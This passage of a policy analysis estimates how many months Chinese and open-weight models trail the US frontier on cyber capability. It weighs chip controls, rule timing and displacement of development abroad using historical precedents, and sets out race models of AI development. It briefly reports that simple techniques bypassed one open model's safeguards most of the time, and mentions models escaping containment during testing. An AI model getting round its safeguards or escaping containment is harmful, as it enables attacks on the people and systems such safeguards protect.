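CAISI borrows its method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 therefore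 has about 14 times the odds of success, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed half the time.

Percentage gaps can make the same models look much closer. Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That figure can't easily be converted into months. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, where both scored close to full marks, and 39 points behind on hacking challenges.

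Epoch AI has compared American and Chinese models since 2023 on an index that combines many tests, and it separately compares open-weight models with closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on Epoch AI's cyber index. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 in July, both overall and on cyber tasks. The table lists these results alongside AISI's estimates.

| Source and date | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Months behind |
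|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, overall | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models, overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
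| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber | 4 to 5 |

Four to seven months is a fair estimate of the lag on cyber tasks in 2026. Adjusting the overall lag won't give the cyber lag, because GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber than overall in CAISI's tests, while Epoch's averages show open-weight models further behind on cyber than overall.

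The December estimate rests on few attempts. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a test on a small corporate network in three out of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Given these results, either model could be somewhat better. AISI also says that its July tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

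Much of the remaining disagreement is about which dates to count between. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview on 24 February, its partners got it on 7 April, and the public got a model of the same grade, with safeguards, in early June. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The gap is about two months between public launches and about six from first internal use to downloadable weights. A regulator worried about attackers should probably count from the day defenders got the model to the day anyone could download its rival, which gives nearly five months.

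Even that assumes the two models are equal, and other evidence suggests GLM-5.3 has limits. It completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's simulations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), although that was Irregular's best result for any open model. But GLM-5.3 is more useful to an attacker than an equally capable model with good safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models.

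The lag also jumps when an American developer releases a new model and falls when a Chinese developer does. Evaluators usually measure it just after a Chinese release, when it is smallest.

Models that developers hold back can distort the figures in either direction. An American company may have a stronger model that no outside evaluator has seen, which would make the true lead longer than the published one. The security consultant Tarah Wheeler suspected in June that Anthropic's competitors were keeping Mythos-like models in reserve. Chinese companies hold back capabilities too. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it, so Moonshot has presumably had a version better at hacking than the one AISI tested. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its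 most advanced models. That would lengthen the measured lag of open-weight models without slowing the Chinese government's own hackers.

Rivals can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. IAPS cites a British estimate that the doubling time for AI cyber capability fell from eight months to four. A model eight months behind at the slower pace can handle tasks half as long as the leader can, while a model five and a half months behind at the faster pace can handle tasks only about 39 percent as long. The open models could therefore have shortened their lag in 2026 while falling further behind in ability, which would help explain why Kimi K3 looked so weak in July beside the best American models.

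### How the April forecasts turned out

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests for such dangers, said the world had to prepare for these capabilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months". *WIRED* reported the remark, and *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* repeats it. Graham offered these as horizons to plan for and gave no probabilities. Based on a seven-month Chinese lag, IAPS estimated that adversaries could reach the level of Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and that of Mythos by November or sooner.

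Both steps came early or on time. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber tests in June, three months earlier than IAPS had estimated. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download in November. Graham's shortest timeline was about right, so an operator who had planned around 12 or 24 months would still have been preparing when these models arrived.

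In July, AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. They did, but one case can't establish that they always will. The next test will come in 2027, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier. If the lag stays between four and seven months, models as good as those that solved AISI's hardest range this month would be free to download between about April and July.

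### What chip controls have done to the gap

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but has changed the rules several times. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

The argument that the controls lengthen the gap is fairly direct. IAPS points out that a country needs chips both to train capable models and to run them, and that models do better on complex cyber tasks with more computation. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that nobody can take chips back once they have left the country, so a mistaken sale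 does lasting damage.

But China is less far behind than its chip capacity alone would predict. It has about a seventh of America's capacity. New capacity is doubling every nine months, and at that pace a sevenfold difference would take a little over two years to make up, yet Epoch puts the average lag at seven months. The comparison is crude, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. It still suggests that distillation, efficient methods and published research have made up for most of the shortage.

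Critics of the controls believe the controls have encouraged this. A company that can't buy enough chips has to learn to use fewer, and Chinese chipmakers get customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In testimony to the House in April, the analyst Kyle Chan described a Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications. If it succeeds, Washington will lose its leverage and face a new competitor. Critics of tighter limits also argue that electricity has become the main bottleneck. If they are right, chip controls matter less and China has an advantage, since Stanford's index ranks it ahead in energy infrastructure.

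Export controls were in force for the whole period that Epoch measured, so nobody can observe what the gap would have been without them. They have most likely lengthened it somewhat, by an amount no one has measured well. The argument about substitutes is mostly about later years, so the controls could lengthen the gap now and shorten it in the 2030s. They do very little to stop attackers who use existing models. A successful attack on AISI's ranges with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and no export rule can prevent a criminal from getting that much computing power.

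### From lead time to a deadline

A rule has its full effect on a model from the day the rule starts until a rival offers the same capability. If the lead time is 7 months and the rule takes 3 months to start, it has its full effect for 4 months. If the rule takes 18 months to start, the rival's model will have been out for 11 months, so the rule never has its full effect on this model. It may still do some good, for example if the rival's model is less reliable or harder to obtain.

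The lead time is uncertain, so the next table uses 4, 7 and 10 months. This range covers AISI's estimates since the start of 2025.

| Lead time | Rule starts after 3 months | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month of full effect | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 4 months | 1 month | 0 |
| 10 months | 7 months | 4 months | 0 |

Suppose the three lead times, 4, 7 and 10 months, are equally likely. An official who uses only the average, 7 months, will expect a rule that starts after 6 months to have 1 month of full effect. The true average is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.7 months, because the effect can't fall below zero. Using only the average lead time therefore understates the expected benefit and leaves out a one-in-three chance that the rule starts too late to have any effect. Officials can do little about how fast a rival works, but preparing the rule in advance could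 let it start after 3 months, which would raise the average effect to 4 months and remove that risk.

The 18-month rule looks better once later models are included. If the lead stays at 7 months, the rule would have its full effect for one month on a model released a year from now, and for all seven months on any model released after the rule starts. A slow rule can therefore be worth passing, as long as its supporters don't present it as an answer to the model that prompted it. They also have to write it for models that don't exist yet, and the lead may have shrunk by the time those models arrive.

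## Estimating whether a rule will push development abroad

Opponents of a strict rule often argue that it will push development abroad, leaving the country with a smaller industry and no extra safety. If they are right, the country's lead over rivals, measured before the rule takes effect, overstates what the rule can achieve, because the rule would help rivals catch up. The argument is hard to test, partly because people use "pushing development abroad" to mean several different things, and a rule causes only some of them.

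### What counts as displacement

A rule may lead a developer to move its headquarters or training runs to another country, domestic customers to switch to a foreign supplier, researchers to take jobs abroad, and investors to back foreign laboratories instead of domestic ones. But rivals would keep improving their models even without the rule. The two effects look much alike in the statistics, since both make foreign products better and more numerous after the rule starts, so critics tend to blame the rule for all of the change.

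Displacement is the share of a rule's safety benefit that disappears because development or use moves beyond the rule's reach. Let B be the harm the rule would prevent if nobody moved or switched, and A the harm it prevents in practice. Then:

displacement = (B − A) / B

A hypothetical rule would prevent 10 attacks a month until a rival offers the same capability 7 months later, so B is 70 attacks. But some customers switch to the rival, and the extra revenue lets it catch up a month sooner. A developer that moved abroad also supplies the people behind 2 of the 10 monthly attacks. The rule therefore prevents 8 attacks a month for 6 months, so A is 48 and displacement is 22/70, or 31 percent. An analyst who had expected the rule to help for a full year would compare 48 with 120 and conclude that displacement was 60 percent. That estimate is too high because 50 of the 72 attacks it attributes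 to displacement come after the rival would have caught up anyway.

The share of business that moves abroad can be very different from the share of a rule's safety benefit that is lost. If a thousand banks switched to a foreign model with equally good safeguards, the domestic developer would lose a lot of money but the public would be almost as safe. If one small laboratory moved and published its weights, which is one of Koonin's fears, attackers everywhere could use them. If the laboratory would have kept those weights private at home, the rule could leave everyone less safe than before, which would mean displacement of more than 100 percent.

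Nobody can observe B, because it describes a world in which people didn't react to the rule. At best, a researcher can find something similar that the rule didn't affect and see how it developed over the same years. Many studies of earlier controls lack such a comparison, and they usually count products, sales or scientific papers rather than harm prevented.

### Customers who switch

In the 1990s the United States limited exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign adversaries and criminals. Until 1996 it controlled products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key can take 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. In late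 1996 the Commerce Department took over and let manufacturers export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a feature that would give the authorities a way to get the key.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and the researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

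Some of this clearly came from customers switching suppliers. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 an American government advisory committee credited it with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the export rule had given the company a way into a much larger business. Other foreign companies advertised that American rules didn't bind them, and one in Estonia promised customers no "political" restrictions on key lengths. The American companies PGP, RSA and Sun also shifted part of their work by buying foreign expertise and keeping it abroad, where looser rules let them ship strong products.

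The count of 805 is much weaker evidence than these examples. Internet use was growing fast, so the number of encryption products would have risen under any rule. The researchers expected that the number of American products had grown too, but they didn't update that count, so they couldn't compare foreign growth with American growth. Some of the growth may also reflect better searching. Mexico's rise from one product to six came from finding a single company that had existed since 1996. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. Even so, Hoffman and colleagues did not claim that the United States was losing the technology to other countries. They thought many countries already had the expertise, noting that foreigners had submitted 10 of the 15 candidates for the next American government encryption standard.

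A rule's effect on safety depends on which users switch to foreign suppliers, as well as how many. A 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets despite export controls on strong encryption. Presumably most people abroad therefore kept using weak American encryption, and the controls kept working against them. But a careful bank or spy had good reason to buy something stronger. AI is likely to be similar. An ordinary user won't change suppliers because a model refuses to write exploits, but an attacker will, so even a small loss of customers could include many of the people the rule was meant to stop.

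The same study suggested that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their ordinary software. In January 2000 the government simplified the rules to rely mainly on a review before sale and reports afterwards, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It still required licenses for sales to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern.

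The satellite industry appears to have lost more business. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, Congress transferred satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department in 1999, as Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) explains. Commercial satellites then came under the same export rules as weapons. American companies had 63 percent of the world market for satellite manufacturing between 1996 and 1998 and 41 percent between 2002 and 2005, according to a study cited in CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from a Washington think tank. (ITAR is the name of the arms-export rules.)

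At least one large customer, the satellite operator Arabsat, left mainly because it feared American export rules, according to The Space Review. In 2003 it bought two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its traditional supplier, Lockheed Martin. Because the rule also covered parts, some European manufacturers began to build satellites without American ones. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes one such satellite, which the operator Eutelsat planned to launch on a Chinese rocket in 2010. The rule kept American space technology away from a potential adversary in this case, as Washington had intended, but the European manufacturer and the Chinese launch company got the business. Price also played a part, since China's launch bid was as much as 40 percent lower than those of Western competitors.

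If the world market had stayed the same size, a fall from 63 to 41 percent would mean that American companies lost about 35 percent of their orders. This is probably closer to an upper limit on the rule's effect than to a good estimate of it. CSIS observed in a separate analysis that other countries had learned to operate useful satellites of their own, and Via Satellite (2008) wrote that the arms-export rules were not the only cause of the losses. A few large orders can also change the figures considerably.

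The lost business was hard to win back. William Reinsch, who had earlier run export controls at the Commerce Department, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the market share was "permanently lost". The Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that two types of satellite on the arms list contained no technology unique to American military industry and were not critical to national security. For those satellites, the rule had driven customers away while providing little safety benefit.

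### Researchers and money

The best-designed study of displacement is about stem cells. In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private donors, companies and states could still pay for work on new ones.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, needed to estimate how American research would have developed without the limit. They took 16 important papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields had taken off in 1998 with American discoveries, but the limit applied to only one of them. The researchers then counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each set of papers every year, since a scientist who builds on earlier work normally cites it. In simplified form, they calculated:

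effect = (change in the US-to-foreign ratio for stem cells) / (change in the same ratio for RNA interference)

A result of 1 would mean the policy had no effect. Dividing by the change in RNA interference research removes the effects of anything that influenced both fields, such as the growth of science in Asia. In 2002 and 2003 the result was about 0.41, so American research was 59 percent lower, relative to foreign research, than expected from the comparison. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29 percent lower on average, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

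We can't tell from a fall in this ratio how much research moved. Suppose American and foreign scientists each used to produce 100 papers a year. A ratio of 0.41 could mean that the Americans now produced 41 and the foreigners still produced 100, so 59 papers' worth of research stopped. It could also mean 58 and 142, so 42 papers' worth moved abroad and none stopped. Someone who wanted to stop the research would count only the part that moved as displacement.

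The cause is also uncertain. The ratio had already fallen by about half in 2001, but the president didn't announce his policy until that August, and papers take months to write and publish. Scientists had been unsure about funding since the 2000 election, and the new administration had put their grant applications on hold. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research.

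Elite universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists fell in 2001 but not significantly afterwards. The funding limit thus did the most lasting damage to laboratories that couldn't easily find other money or partners abroad. An AI rule with high fixed costs might similarly hurt small developers more than the companies whose models are most dangerous.

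*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) seems to contradict this earlier study, because it found no significant overall decline. Between 1999 and 2010, American scientists contributed to 34 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 29 percent of other stem cell papers and 34 percent of papers on RNA interference. But only 42 of the period's 1,847 embryonic stem cell papers appeared in the five years after the first breakthrough, so a deep fall in those years would hardly affect the total. Both studies are compatible with an early slump followed by a recovery. American stem cell research could survive two or three bad years, but AI moves faster, and a delay that long would be several times the present lead over rivals.

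Vakili and colleagues also found that much of the work moved within the United States, towards states with their own funding. Some went abroad. American scientists chose partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Research on creating new cell lines, which the policy targeted, did decline. The effect was larger in other countries with stricter limits. Germany, France, Japan and other restrictive countries contributed 11 percent of embryonic stem cell papers but 28 percent of other stem cell papers, though public attitudes rather than law may explain some of this gap.

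Foreign governments and scientists may also speed up because they see an opening. In interviews the study cites, people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said American reluctance made the field a good one to enter. Only effort beyond the baseline of what they would have done anyway counts as displacement.

There is less evidence that the scientists themselves left. California Stem Cell Report (2006) quotes a survey in which American stem cell scientists were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received job offers in the previous year, especially from abroad. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes that the international offers were too few to support firm conclusions, and that receiving an offer doesn't mean a scientist moved. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that scientists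 preferred countries with permissive policies. Among American scientists, however, China appealed mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

### Defenders who neither move nor switch

The closest precedent for a rule on cyber-capable models is the export control on intrusion software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added such software to its list. The US Commerce Department published a draft American version in 2015, and security researchers, large software vendors and companies that run bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) objected strongly. The United States then declined to adopt the original text (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*). The member countries later narrowed the control, which since December 2017 has exempted vulnerability disclosure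 and responses to attacks.

We can't tell from this history how many American companies the original rule would have driven abroad, because the United States never applied it. The objections concerned a different problem. According to Happe and colleagues, controls like this hinder routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. A researcher in Ohio who needs a licence to report a flaw in a German product may keep it to herself. The flaw would then remain open even though no company had moved and no customer had switched, so a study that counted only relocations would miss this harm.

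Many of the objectors would have had to obey the rule, so they had some reason to exaggerate its effects. Still, the governments involved found the problem serious enough to change the text. That took them four years, far longer than any AI model has so far kept its lead.

### What AI companies have done

AI companies' threats to move are easier to document than actual moves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several such threats. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, but it stayed. In 2025 the company warned the American government that "regulatory arbitrage" would send development to places with little oversight. A company negotiating over a rule has good reason to give such warnings whether or not it would leave.

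Surveys of intentions have a similar weakness. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 percent of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The survey covered technology companies in general, and the group's evidence pointed to a shortage of capital and skilled staff. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri cites, likewise blames Europe's technology gap mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. She accepts that digital regulation adds real costs, particularly for small companies.

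Baidu, a Chinese company, held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. It didn't move abroad to avoid the assessment, presumably because most of its customers were in China. It is unclear whether any of those customers used a rival product in the meantime.

Customers can probably move much faster than developers. A satellite operator may wait years for its next order, but a company can often switch to another AI model the same day. Hugging Face did something like this in July when it turned to a Chinese model. A frontier developer leaving the United States would need new data centres, electricity and permission to export its chips, and would have to persuade its staff to come. Some might be willing, since the Chinese diaspora, which found China attractive in the stem cell survey, is a large part of this field. Abiri reports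 that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China.

Suppliers can lose customers without doing less research, at least for a while. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025 because of new limits on chip exports to China. But Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had reduced innovation at the affected companies, which spent more on research. A few years may be too short to judge this, because a company can rely on sales to its other customers while foreign competitors grow.

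### Rules tied to a market

The American encryption and satellite controls covered products based on their origin, so a foreign buyer could avoid them by choosing a supplier from another country. A rule that covers everything sold in a country is harder to avoid by moving, because it applies no matter where the product was built.

Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs a developer $50 million a year, that training its models abroad would cost an extra $30 million, and that customers in the regulating country bring in $2 billion of profit. If the rule covers only models trained in that country, the developer saves $20 million by moving its training abroad, and it can still sell to the same customers. If the rule covers models sold there, moving saves nothing, because the developer could avoid the $50 million cost only by giving up the $2 billion. The EU's AI Act takes this second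 approach, applying to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based.

Market size therefore matters a great deal. A small country whose customers brought in $20 million would lose the model, or at least get it late. Its hospitals and utilities might then turn to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards.

A developer could also try to avoid a rule by splitting into separate legal entities. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Their sample wording doesn't mention where the spending takes place. They expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries, but note that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that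 the split would be obvious.

Market rules still have large gaps. They don't stop criminals from downloading foreign models or prevent accidents during testing in other countries. A government that wants to prevent accidents in its own laboratories has to regulate the work done there and accept that some of it could move abroad. Export licences, such as those the Commerce Department required for Anthropic's models in June, have the same weakness as the encryption controls, because customers abroad can buy from someone else.

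To measure displacement from its own rule, a government should choose a comparison before the rule starts. It could ask hospitals, utilities and security companies what share of their AI use goes to foreign models, both for security work that the rule affects and for something it doesn't affect, such as translation. Suppose the foreign share rises from 10 to 25 percent for security work and from 10 to 18 percent for translation. The 8-point rise in translation shows that foreign models have become more attractive in general, so the rule is probably responsible for only the other 7 of the 15 points in security work. This estimate would be too low if some customers who switched because of the rule moved their translation as well. Furman and colleagues decided against using other kinds of stem cells as their main comparison for a similar reason, since scientists could easily switch between them.

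### Whether fewer rules would buy a lasting lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks governments worry too much that regulation will put them behind rivals. He calls the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this idea depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

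Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is that, in a popular chatbot ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. These percentages are a poor guide to the lag in time, which has averaged about seven months since 2023. Each American lead has been short, but American companies have kept getting new ones, and a government could reasonably want that to continue. Abiri argues more convincingly against the hope that a country can win one decisive victory and then add safety rules at leisure.

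Short leads also weaken the case for some of the rules he wants to protect. A country with a short lead gives up little by slowing down, but it also gains little by keeping its own model from attackers. The argument works best for rules whose benefit doesn't depend on being ahead, such as containment during testing. An American laboratory that lets a model escape does the same damage whether or not a Chinese laboratory has a similar one.

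Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is mixed. Financial companies that completed a British scheme for testing new products under supervision raised 6.6 times as much investment as others, but those companies were probably stronger to begin with. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator with deadlines works faster than a slow one, but we can't infer from it how fast companies would move with no review. He also accepts that bad rules do harm, and cites American banking reforms that cost the industry more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks.

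The past cases partly support him. Encryption expertise had spread widely before the United States relaxed its controls, and American stem cell research recovered while the funding limit was still in force. The satellite industry fits his argument less well, because it lost customers who did not come back, even if the rule was only one of the reasons.

The ERNIE Bot example is also awkward for his argument. He cites it to show that China restricts its developers too, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only Western companies face rules. But the review delayed ERNIE Bot by six months, about as long as the whole American lead in cyber capability. Most leading Chinese models later passed the same review within weeks, once the authorities had standardised the paperwork, so much of the delay may have come from the rule being new. Uncertainty may also have hurt American stem cell research,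 which fell by about half in the year scientists were waiting to learn what the policy would be.

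## Weighing a rule that is too weak against one that is too strict

An official who has rough estimates of the danger, the lead time and the displacement can combine them in one calculation. The answer won't be accurate, but working it out helps the official see which estimates matter most and how long a rule is worth keeping.

### A worked calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, with no rule in place, a new cyber-capable model creates a 0.5 percent chance each month of an attack or accident costing $50 billion, roughly five times the damage from NotPetya. The expected loss is 0.005 × $50 billion, or $250 million a month. If nobody moved abroad or switched to a foreign model, a licensing rule would prevent 60 percent of this loss, making it worth $150 million a month. If displacement abroad cancels 30 percent of that benefit, the rule is worth $105 million a month.

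The rule also has costs. Developers spend money on complying, and defenders get the model later, so some flaws stay open for longer. If these costs come to $60 million a month, the net gain is $45 million a month, or $270 million over a lead time of 6 months. In symbols:

net monthly gain = p × L × r × (1 − d) − C

Here p is the monthly chance of the disaster, L is the loss it causes, r is the share of that loss the rule would prevent if nobody moved or switched, d is the displacement, and C is the monthly cost of the rule.

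The rule breaks even when 150 × (1 − d) = 60, which gives a displacement of 0.6, twice the estimate. There is less room for error in the probability. If the monthly chance of disaster is really 0.25 percent, half the estimate, the rule loses $7.5 million a month. An error of that size is easy to make, since uncertainty about a single step between break-in and outage can change the estimated risk fortyfold. In this example, it would therefore be more useful to debate the size of the danger than whether companies will leave, which is often the focus of arguments about a rule.

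### When the rule should end

Once a rival releases a model with the same capability, attackers can use that one instead. Suppose the rule then prevents only 10 percent of the expected loss, while its costs stay the same.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars a month | Before the rival's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the rule | 250 | 250 |
| Loss prevented if there were no displacement | 150 | 25 |
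| Loss prevented with displacement of 0.3 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Compliance and delayed defence | 60 | 60 |
| Net gain | 45 | −42.5 |

Losses of $42.5 million a month cancel the rule's earlier gain of $270 million in just over 6 months. The rule's net result is a gain of $15 million after a year and a loss of $240 million after 18 months.

With these numbers, any rule of this kind reaches its break-even point after slightly more than twice the lead time. An annual review is therefore just soon enough if the lead is 6 months. If the lead is 4 months, the rule will already have lost $160 million by then. Nobody knows the lead time in advance, so the law should require a review when a rival releases a comparable model, as well as on a fixed date.

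Officials could keep part of the rule after the review. The rule still prevents $17.5 million of losses a month, so a version that cost less than that would be worth keeping. For example, officials might let defenders have the model immediately but still require developers to report serious incidents.

A rule like this one should lapse on its review date unless officials renew it, because if ending it takes a new law, it will probably outlast its usefulness. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The drawback of automatic expiry is that a useful rule might lapse because Congress or an agency was busy with something else.

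### What the calculation omits

The calculation uses a single figure for the loss, although the worst cases could be far more expensive. If one such disaster in a hundred cost $2 trillion instead of $50 billion, the average loss would rise to $69.5 billion, and the rule's net gain before the rival's release would almost double, from $45 million to $86 million a month. Nobody has the data to tell whether the right frequency is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so people on either side can choose the one that gives the answer they want.

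The monthly sum also leaves out that some harm is irreversible. A government can allow a delayed release later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to wait, but it must be weighed against the irreversible harm that waiting can cause, for example if a patient dies because attackers used a flaw that the delayed model would have found.

A government weighing the two errors may count only its own country's losses, but an American rule can prevent attacks on hospitals in Portugal and can also delay repairs to their software. If foreigners gain more from the rule than they lose, a government that considers only its own citizens will make it too weak.

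Finally, the rule may help rivals catch up. If it brings the rival's release forward by one month, the rule gains $45 million a month for 5 months instead of 6 and loses $42.5 million a month for 7 months instead of 6. The result for the year falls from a gain of $15 million to a loss of $72.5 million. If the displacement figure already includes this effect, subtracting it here would count it twice.

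### Models of a race

The lead time depends partly on how much risk rival developers will take to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

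A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two amounts are equal:

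s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is greater than 1

With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, both teams in a race between two choose complete safety. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity between the five reduces the chance of disaster to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

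More surprisingly, information increases the danger in the model. With the same µ and e, the chance of disaster is zero when neither of two teams knows anything about anyone's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. If this were generally true, governments should hesitate to publish their test results.

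Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that it depends on the assumption that the team with the highest c − s always wins. They add luck to a race between two states. A state that leads by k, measured in c − s, wins with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88 percent chance if m is 20. In the main simulation, making capabilities public was more dangerous than letting each state know only its own when m was above about 6, and safer when m was lower. Public information reduces the pressure on states that are far apart, but leads close rivals to cut corners on safety. When m is lower, luck matters more, so close rivals gain less by cutting corners.

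Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. After the launch of Sputnik, by contrast, the United States sped up its satellite programme because it had learned that its rival was slightly ahead. These cases help explain the model but are a weak test of it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

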